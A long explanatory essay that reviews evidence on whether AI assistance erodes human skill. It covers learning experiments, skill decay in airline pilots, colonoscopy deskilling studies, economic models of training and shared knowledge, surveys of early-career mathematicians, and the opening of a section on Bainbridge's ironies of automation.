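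This fits the results, but it doesn't prove that AI slowed anyone down or helped anyone win. Programmers who were going to improve slowly anyway may have turned to AI. The finalists also had coaches and strong teammates, which could make their practice records less informative about their progress. Yao excluded many users because they were not active enough after ChatGPT's release. When the analysis includes less active users, the finalists with a stronger AI-style pattern also gain less.

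The two main results also rest on different measures. The open-site result compares people with a stronger pattern to people with a weaker one, while the contest result concerns changes in each person's own practice. On the open site, people whose practice changed more did not gain less, which counts against reading that site's result as harm from adopting AI.

The pattern may not even reflect AI. The shift in practice style does not closely match the release dates of Copilot or ChatGPT, and it is largest on fairly hard problems, not the easiest ones, which AI handled better at the time. Yao says that a gradual change in how people practise could fit these facts as well. The study is valuable because it follows real practice for years and includes a supervised test, but it is weaker evidence against AI-assisted learning than the Turkish experiment.

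### When people kept the gains

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts the Turkish trial with a study of 5,172 customer support agents at one firm, in which people seem to have learned from AI simply by using it. An AI assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, with larger gains for newer and less skilled agents. When the system went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

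Tsipursky suggests that the agents got feedback that the pupils did not. An agent edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and can soon try again with another customer. A pupil who copies a solution learns only whether it was right or wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested. Outages at one firm are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and speed in customer chats is a narrow measure of skill.

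The second contrary result comes from a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in an undergraduate physics course. Students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, and felt more engaged and motivated, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. Trifonov and Levit stress that this tutor was carefully designed. The trial also compared AI teaching with a class, whereas in the Turkish trial a teacher taught everybody first and the AI helped only with practice. A good AI tutor may therefore improve on a class even if an ordinary chatbot is a poor aid to practice.

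The most informative contrary case may be an experiment with practising patent lawyers by the economist David Autor and colleagues. Their advance plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to give about two thirds of the lawyers a specialised AI tool for their daily work and train them to use it. All the lawyers would draft and critique patent text in two rounds three months apart, and experts who didn't know which lawyers had the tool would mark the drafts and critiques.

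According to Yao's summary of the findings, published in September 2026, the tool improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it, and junior lawyers with AI matched senior ones. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the tool. The juniors showed no average gain, but they had more poor scores and more good ones than juniors who had never had it.

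An average can hide gains for some juniors and losses for others. Suppose ten juniors would each have scored 3 out of 5 without AI. If five score 2 and five score 4 after three months with it, the average is still 3. Autor and colleagues think the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. They also suggest that a lawyer may need some existing expertise to learn much from AI-assisted work.

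In the call centre, by contrast, novices gained the most. Perhaps a new agent can recognise a good reply to a customer and reuse it, while a new lawyer can't yet tell why one patent claim is stronger than another.

### Tools that leave the learner something to do

These results favour tools that let people try a problem before they see the answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people without AI had to attempt each problem first and were shown the correct solution if they got it wrong, while people with the assistant could get the solution straight away.

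Trifonov and Levit propose making this order the default when someone wants to learn. The learner tells the AI which step to withhold, attempts that step, gets help only where necessary, and then tries a related problem alone. Their example is the proof that √2 is irrational, which means that no fraction *p/q* equals it. If a fraction in lowest terms did, then *p*² = 2*q*², which forces *p* and then *q* to be even, so the fraction was not in lowest terms. The AI must not reveal this contradiction. Afterwards it asks why the same argument fails for √4, which is 2. A learner who has only memorised the proof will probably get stuck, because *p*² = 4*q*² forces *p* to be even but not *q*.

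They have not yet tested the whole scheme, and they warn that a leading question can give away as much as an answer. Withholding help can also go too far, because beginners often need to see a worked example before they can attempt anything. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

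People can get round a tool that withholds answers. Anthropic points out that the major AI services already have learning modes, but a tired student can switch to the ordinary mode or open another chatbot. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another staff member made sure pupils opened nothing else. The tutor's good result therefore applies to pupils who had no easier way to get the answer, and may not hold for homework. Liu and colleagues call such features "band-aids" and want AI companies to build general assistants that take account of what people can do after using them.

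### Tests without AI

Supervised tests are harder to get around. Yao reports that in August 2026 a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended supervised exams, oral exams and portfolios built up over a semester. The committee suggested that courses could allow unrestricted AI use on assignments if they prohibit it in the main assessment. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* takes a similar view of courses that mainly test factual knowledge, and recommends that teachers assume students will use AI on any assessment they can't supervise.

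Asking study participants not to use AI does not reliably stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

A test only measures skill, but people might practise differently if they know one is coming. Yao's data can't show whether the programming contests encourage better practice or only eliminate people who practised badly. The experiments give some reason to doubt that tests improve practice, because the Turkish pupils had an exam at the end of every session and still asked the chatbot for answers. However, their practice scores also counted towards their grades, which rewarded copying. The MIT committee's approach would work better if assignments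 carried few marks or none.

Frequent small tests also show learners how much they have learned. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly believed that it had improved their exam results. Amateurs are in a worse position because nobody sets them an exam. But they have no marks to gain by copying, whereas nearly all the people in these studies were working for pay or grades. A hobbyist learning with AI can check how much they have learned by writing the next small program without it.

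## How experienced workers lose unaided skill

Most people in the previous section's studies were learning something new. A surgeon or pilot with decades of experience already has the skill but may lose some of it when a machine does part of the work. Most research on skill decay covers people who stop practising altogether. A few studies follow professionals who keep doing the job with automation, and their results suggest a different kind of loss from the one seen in people who stop.

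### How fast a skill fades without use

In 1906 an experimenter named Swift reported teaching himself to type over 50 days, stopping for just over two years and then starting again. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites this among several early self-experiments in which people could not match their old performance straight away but needed much less practice to recover it than to learn it.

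The best-known review is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which covered 53 articles. People tested within a day of training had lost almost no skill. Those tested after more than a year without practice scored 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations lower (Tatel gives both figures). Accuracy declined more than speed, and performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. But half the data came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

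Tatel updated this work with 457 sources on skills that involve movement, such as resuscitation, surgical techniques and sports. The textbook forgetting curve drops steeply at first and then levels off. For these skills, Tatel instead fitted a small early loss followed by a steady decline. The estimated change in accuracy after *m* months without regular use, in standard deviations, is

$$d = -0.25 - 0.08m$$

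After nine months this gives −0.97, a drop of about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who finished training at the 90th percentile would fall to about the 61st percentile of end-of-training scores, and someone who finished in the middle would fall to about the 16th. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of the analysis, estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after 13.

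The straight line is a rough guide. A curve fitted the accuracy data better, but Tatel rejected it because it implied that people would at some point start improving without practice. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap.

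Tatel also thinks the studies may underestimate the losses, because many averaged several attempts after the gap and people relearn quickly during a test. The first attempt matters more when resuscitating a patient than when getting back on a bicycle. In one study Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

People retained skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones, perhaps because they had put more effort into learning the complex ones. They also retained skill at real tasks better than at artificial laboratory tasks. Occasional use of a skill during a gap in practice slowed the loss of accuracy. This result matters most for professionals who use automation, since few of them stop using their skills completely.

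### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found that pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the plane by hand, the skill people often worry that automation will erode. But they had trouble keeping track of the flight mentally.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Yet when the pilots flew arrivals this way, they strayed off course on just one of 48 assignments. They missed 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments, compared with 4 and 1 with the autopilot on. Casner and colleagues describe the hand-flying as slightly rusty.

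The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground instead of the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and moves from one point to the next by itself. They had all trained thoroughly in beacon navigation but no longer practised it.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who got it wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
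| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study remembered how to work the equipment. They made most of their mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot made none of the errors that the researchers describe.

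The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then made some instruments give false readings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. When one altimeter was faulty, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, and half of the 16 did so at least four times.

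This matches the results of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees still controlled the aircraft well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and picturing the plane's position. The modern pilots lost the mental practice even though they were flying hundreds of hours a year.

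Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they use the time it saves to think about something else.

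With only 16 pilots, these correlations are imprecise, and a wandering mind could cause errors during the test without any earlier loss of skill. Nobody had tested the same pilots years before, so the loss is an inference from their training and their mistakes. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to point out problems that a real copilot would mention. The contrast between manual and mental skills is harder to explain away, because it appeared in the same pilots.

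Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling by AI concerns doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to inspect its lining, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

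Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen, and it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

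In the three months before the AI system arrived, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main weakness is the simple before-and-after comparison. No centres without AI took part, so the study could not use a difference-in-differences estimate to subtract the effect of anything else that changed that winter.

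One such change was that the later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors find far fewer adenomas in people under 60. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over or under 60, the estimated effect hardly changed. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was missing from more than a third of patients' records.

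The workload is a more serious problem. Colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they rushed.

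The results with AI add to the doubt that the doctors lost skill. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was less often than they had before without it, although this difference could be chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were overworked, detection would have been low with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors had become worse at detecting adenomas themselves. They suggest that doctors in the randomised trials may also have become worse, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

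The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could easily be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months.

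The study showed no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for the study to rule out a difference.

### Forgetting or paying less attention?

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had decades of experience and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Three months of working this way is unlikely to have caused the kind of skill decay that Tatel measured.

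A change in attention is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy with AI, and a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Out of habit, doctors might still wait for the AI to mark something when they are working without it.

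Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favorable interpretation, "skill reallocation", in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be harmful only if they lost the vigilance they need when the AI is off or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish data contain no evidence that the doctors got better at anything else.

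In a reply to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and agreed that the field needs well-designed trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### A contrary result from Norway

The largest follow-up so far did not find deskilling. It shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this count didn't require a laboratory report.

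| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse after the AI was gone and three did better. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seemed to keep some of that gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

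The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. This also favours reduced attention over forgetting as the explanation, since people can start looking carefully again much faster than they can relearn a skill.

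The difference may have other causes. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked using it, and doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps, which are presumably the easiest to miss. And the study ran for more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors.

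Pedersen and colleagues raise this last problem about another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. On present evidence, experienced doctors may well become less vigilant while they use AI, but nobody has shown that they lose the underlying ability.

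Clinicians are more worried than this evidence justifies. According to Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a 2026 survey of American health workers feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey did not test their skills.

### Practice without the machine

The obvious remedy is to make people practise without the tool. Aviation has long had rules to keep pilots in practice. Casner and colleagues wrote in 2014 that under American rules, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility, but they lost the right to fly on instruments after six months. The shorter limit reflects the finding that mental skills fade faster than control of the aircraft.

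Such limits are aimed at pilots who stop flying, and do much less for a busy airline pilot who rarely has to navigate without a computer. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation to practise, and 11 of the 16 pilots in the simulator study at least sometimes flew without the autopilot. But they usually kept the flight director on, so they practised moving the controls but not making the decisions. None of the 16 practised navigating without the computer, the task on which they later made their worst mistakes.

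Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of the mental tasks, either in flight or in training, and think computer-based simulators could be enough. The practice would have to be varied. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the simulated failures, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar cases. Casner and colleagues also consider having pilots follow the automation more actively, but they doubt how well people can stay focused on a system that almost never fails.

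Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled colonoscopy practice with the AI off, on patients or in simulation. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search the bowel systematically.

The Polish doctors, however, already had many days without AI, and their detection appeared to fall on those days. If the effect is real, switching the system off now and then is not enough to prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track detection with and without AI separately, which would at least let doctors see when they had started to look less carefully. No trial has tested whether this helps, or how long a break from AI a doctor would need.

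## Whether fewer learners means fewer experts

The pilots and doctors in the previous section will retire, and their successors will come from people learning now. Some experts start as amateurs, like the children who play Go for fun and later turn professional. Others start in junior jobs, where they learn from experienced colleagues. If abundant AI output reduces the number of learners, it could reduce the number of experts years later, even if those who continue learn as much as before.

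### The best player and the thousandth-best surgeon

If skill among *n* learners follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected skill of the best one is roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

For a million learners the square root is 5.26, and for half a million it is 5.12. Losing half the learners therefore lowers the expected best by only about 0.13 standard deviations. For men's height, that would be about a centimetre. (The formula puts both levels about 0.4 too high, but the difference between them is nearly right.)

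In *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, Charness and Gerchak (1996) used this kind of reasoning to explain why Russians and men dominated chess. They found that the expected best rises by about 0.7 standard deviations with each step on a logarithmic scale of group size. If a step means ten times as many players, which fits a bell curve for groups of around a thousand, halving a group lowers its expected best by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gaps they predicted from player numbers were very close to the real ones, although researchers have since argued about whether player numbers explain the gap between men and women.

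The number of Go players in Japan roughly halved between 2006 and 2021. The formula implies that this would lower the expected skill of the best Japanese player by about 0.13 standard deviations. Professional Go players in general got better after strong programs appeared, so better training can apparently make up for a loss of this size.

The arithmetic is much less reassuring for surgery, because a country needs thousands of good enough surgeons rather than one superb one. If one learner in 1,000 reaches a fixed standard, a million learners produce 1,000 experts. If a random half of those learners leave before reaching it, 500 experts remain.

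However, the people who leave are unlikely to be a random half of learners. The table shows what happens if they differ in commitment from those who stay, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between commitment and eventual skill.

| Who leaves | Experts left, of 1,000 | Fall in the expected best (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 500 | 0.1 |
| The less committed half | about 970 | almost none |
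| The more committed half | about 30 | 1.0 |

With a weaker correlation of 0.3, about 850 experts remain if the less committed half leaves and about 150 if the more committed half leaves. The number of remaining experts can therefore depend far more on which learners leave than on how many do.

The model in the first section suggests the milder case, because the people who stop are those who were only just willing to practise. The evidence is mixed. On Pixiv, uploads fell most among the most active illustrators, though people who post less may not have given up. Among competitive programmers, AI-style practice was associated with slower progress on an open website. The association was not significant among finalists in supervised contests, who are presumably more committed than most.

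These calculations also treat each person's eventual skill as fixed, but it depends partly on who teaches them, and somebody has to pay for the teaching.

### Paying for training with simple work

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker away once trained. Apprenticeships get round this because the trainee, in return for training, works for a while for less than their work is worth, as the economist Luis Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight (2026). Modern office jobs have a similar arrangement. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, and so recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave.

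AI can now do much of this simple work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a junior's work is worth 60, the wage is 45, and the remaining 15 pays for a senior colleague's teaching time. If AI does the same work for 20, the firm has no reason to pay a junior 45 for it, and nothing is left over for teaching.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when such a bargain survives. This depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which their revised version defines as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter because the master has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

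A stripped-down example shows how *e* can come into it. Suppose a trained lawyer produces work worth 1 a year, and a trainee who has learned a share *x* of the trade produces *x*, all of which the master keeps. The trainee can leave at any time and earn *x* a year elsewhere. A master who teaches too fast loses the trainee, and one who teaches too slowly has an unproductive trainee. If training lasts *T* years and the trainee discounts the future at a rate *r*, staying is exactly as attractive as leaving when the share learned by year *t* is

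$$x(t) = e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The master's income in year *t*, discounted back to the start, is then $e^{-rt} \times e^{-r(T-t)} = e^{-rT}$. This is the same every year, so the total is $Te^{-rT}$, which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. At a discount rate of 10%, that means ten years of training. The master teaches the trainee a share of 1/*e*, or about 37%, straight away.

AI that can replace anyone with less than 30% of the knowledge makes no difference here, because no trainee works at that level. If AI can replace anyone below 60%, the master must teach 60% at the start, leaving only 40% to exchange for work. Training lasts about five years, and the master's total income falls from 3.7 to 3.1. If AI reaches 90%, training lasts about one year and the master earns 0.9, which may not cover the cost of teaching. AI that also makes trained lawyers more productive raises the ratio and makes the bargain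 safer.

The example leaves out both wages and trainees who learn for reasons other than future pay. But it suggests that automating the simplest tasks may be harmless, while automating those in the middle of training could be dangerous. Applying the condition to a real profession would require measuring the ratio in that profession.

### Surgeons who watched the robot

Surgical robots limited trainees' hands-on practice well before generative AI. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, and a trainee in that role gradually takes on more of the operation. With a robot, one surgeon at a console can control all the instruments.

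For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane followed robotic and open surgery at five hospitals for two years and interviewed people at 13 other leading teaching hospitals. The usual way of learning worked well in open surgery, but robotic surgery greatly limited what trainees could do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". American surgeons used robots in more than 693,000 operations in 2017, up 73% since 2012, so the limits affected a large share of the skills a new surgeon might need.

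According to Axios' *AI unready* (2019), trainees still finished their residencies licensed to operate with robots, but most had barely been trained to do so. Some found other ways to practise, which Beane calls "shadow learning". In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, he writes that they broke training norms out of sight, and that their hospitals tolerated it because of the results.

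This is good evidence that a tool can take practice away from learners without reducing their number. The problem would not have appeared in a count of trainees or new licences. The study observed how people trained, but it did not measure patient outcomes or whether the new surgeons caught up later. The robots also weren't AI. A surgeon controlled them, so the expert kept practising while the trainee got less practice. Axios reports that Beane found young professionals similarly unprepared in banking and law enforcement, where the technology included early AI.

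### Learning from a worse teacher

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes how expertise can suffer even if every junior finds a job and gets plenty of practice. The model concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working beside an expert and can't fully get from a manual. In the model, each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Machines can do some but not all of the routine work, so each expert who produces anything hires several novices.

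The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices would pay for a place, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so the most they can offer is unpaid work. Automation makes that work less useful to the expert.

If 100 top experts each take ten novices (invented numbers) and automation reduces the need to six, 400 novices have to learn elsewhere. In the model, they find work with weaker experts, who can now hire them. Output rises at first because machines do the routine work better and more experts are producing. But those 400 novices learn less, and a generation later they pass on less to their own novices. Growth slows, and the harm to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain.

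Automation can also save the top experts supervision time and let them run more projects. If each expert goes from one project with ten novices to two projects with six novices each, they work with 12 novices instead of ten, and the best knowledge spreads faster. Ide predicts no loss whenever the number of novices working with the best experts stays the same or grows. New kinds of work that need many juniors also maintain or increase that number.

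It is a strong assumption that juniors copy an expert's skill exactly. They can end up knowing more than their teachers, or learn little from a brilliant expert who has no time for them. In the basic version, Ide also assumes that every kind of routine work gives novices the same access to the expert's knowledge, but relaxes this later. Juniors would presumably lose less if automation removed only photocopying, for example.

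Little direct evidence shows whether AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and thinks the early evidence fits a loss of places better than an expansion of them. Testing this would require following young workers from firm to firm, because junior jobs could provide worse training even if their total number stayed the same.

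### White-collar workers who were not hired

The total may be falling too. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than laid off.

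Most of the 1.5 million are jobs that were never created, and their number assumes that the old trend would have continued. AI is also unlikely to be the only cause, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do much less office work than current systems. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that some employers may be cutting costs because they expect gains from AI. For someone looking for a first job, it makes little difference whether AI can already do the work or the employer only expects it to.

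Job advertisement data are more informative about juniors. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the whole economy it barely changed. Comparing the two resembles a difference-in-differences analysis, but industries that use AI may also have hired unusually many juniors during the pandemic.

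The change is also fairly small. If 20% of postings in an industry were normally for beginners (an invented figure), the share would now be between 18.4% and 19.4%. That fall alone would leave most training places intact. But the loss would be larger if the total number of postings also fell, and postings don't show how much experienced colleagues teach the juniors who get hired.

A young person who can't get an office job may learn another trade well. The professions that stopped hiring then lose expertise, but they may not notice for years because their experienced staff are still there.

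### Shared knowledge that nobody adds to

People who practise a skill sometimes leave behind material that others can learn from. When a programmer asks a question in public, for example, thousands of other people can read the answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, models what happens if AI removes the reason to make that effort.

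Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, set out these assumptions. General knowledge, such as the principles of pathology, is shared and builds up slowly. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Each is worth more when combined with the other. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. AI supplies the answer about the patient without adding to that shared knowledge. The more accurate it is, the less reason the doctor has to work through the case.

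Kallel and El Louadi offer a simplified equation for the stock of general knowledge *G* from one period to the next:

$$G_{\text{next}} = (1 - \delta)G + \lambda e$$

Here *e* is human effort (no longer the constant 2.72), λ is how much that effort adds, and δ is the share of knowledge that is lost, for instance when people retire. If 5% is lost each year and effort adds 4 points, the stock settles at 80, where losses and additions balance. If AI reduces effort by a quarter, the addition falls to 3 points and the stock settles at 60. (These numbers are invented.)

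That decline becomes a collapse only if the smaller stock of shared knowledge makes effort less worthwhile, which reduces effort again and shrinks the stock further. AI gets worse too, because it draws on the same knowledge. More accurate AI can therefore make society worse off beyond some point, even though it gives better answers at first.

There is no loss if people keep up their effort when AI improves, and no collapse if they reduce it only moderately. Curiosity, professional norms or a legal duty could all keep them working. A profession full of people like the fiddler in the first section is safe. The paper does not estimate how strongly effort responds to AI, so it shows that collapse is possible but not that it is likely.

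The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues in which questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But people may be reasoning just as much in private chats or company documents, where researchers can't observe them. They may also spend the time saved on harder problems and publish the results.

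Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI cannot add to general knowledge. Recent results in mathematics make their objection much stronger. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in October the company released solutions to more than 700 other open problems. These results add to general knowledge by any ordinary standard, although people can build on a proof only once somebody understands it.

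### Young mathematicians

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students (about 85%) and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. It asked whether their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had changed over the past couple of months, and 69.9% said it had fallen. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release.

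*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) also reports that only 9% of respondents thought their chance of staying had risen. About 76% expected AI to make a permanent academic job harder to get. 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

The seventy percent includes everyone whose estimate dropped, so somebody who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as somebody who has decided to quit, and the figure can't be read as a forecast of how many will leave. The survey spread through department email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues say it isn't a rigorous scientific study. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which the open source research in the first section suggests people do poorly. Still, a large majority of a fairly broad group reported the same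 change within a few months, and many gave specific reasons.

Some of these reasons suggest that the people who leave could be unusually committed to doing mathematics themselves. One respondent might quit because they enjoy the "maximum AI" version of the subject less than their usual work. Another avoids AI to develop as a mathematician, and fears losing jobs to students who use it and publish more. A third expects mathematics to keep attracting people, but "a different crowd". If the new crowd is just as able, the number of experts won't necessarily fall, though their skills may differ.

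The answers also describe students doing simple work in exchange for training. One mathematician's first paper came about because an older student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do them easily, but the mathematician learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD, and wants other mathematicians to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could finish them.

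Mathematics can afford to do this more easily than a law firm can, because universities and public funders already pay for much of the training. They could stop paying, though, and one respondent worries that administrators will choose $2,000 of AI use over a postdoc at $40,000 a year.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that papers alone are no longer decisive evidence of ability. They propose that the field rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring to select and train people. This would give students who work slowly through a problem themselves a way to show what they have learned.

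## What overseeing AI requires of people

As AI takes over more of a profession's work, the people still in it spend more time checking what AI produces. The last claim in the first section's chain is that they will check it badly if they no longer practise the work themselves. That claim is more than forty years old and was first made about industrial control rooms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer has taken over routine control. Designers automate such plants partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave the operators every task they can't work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

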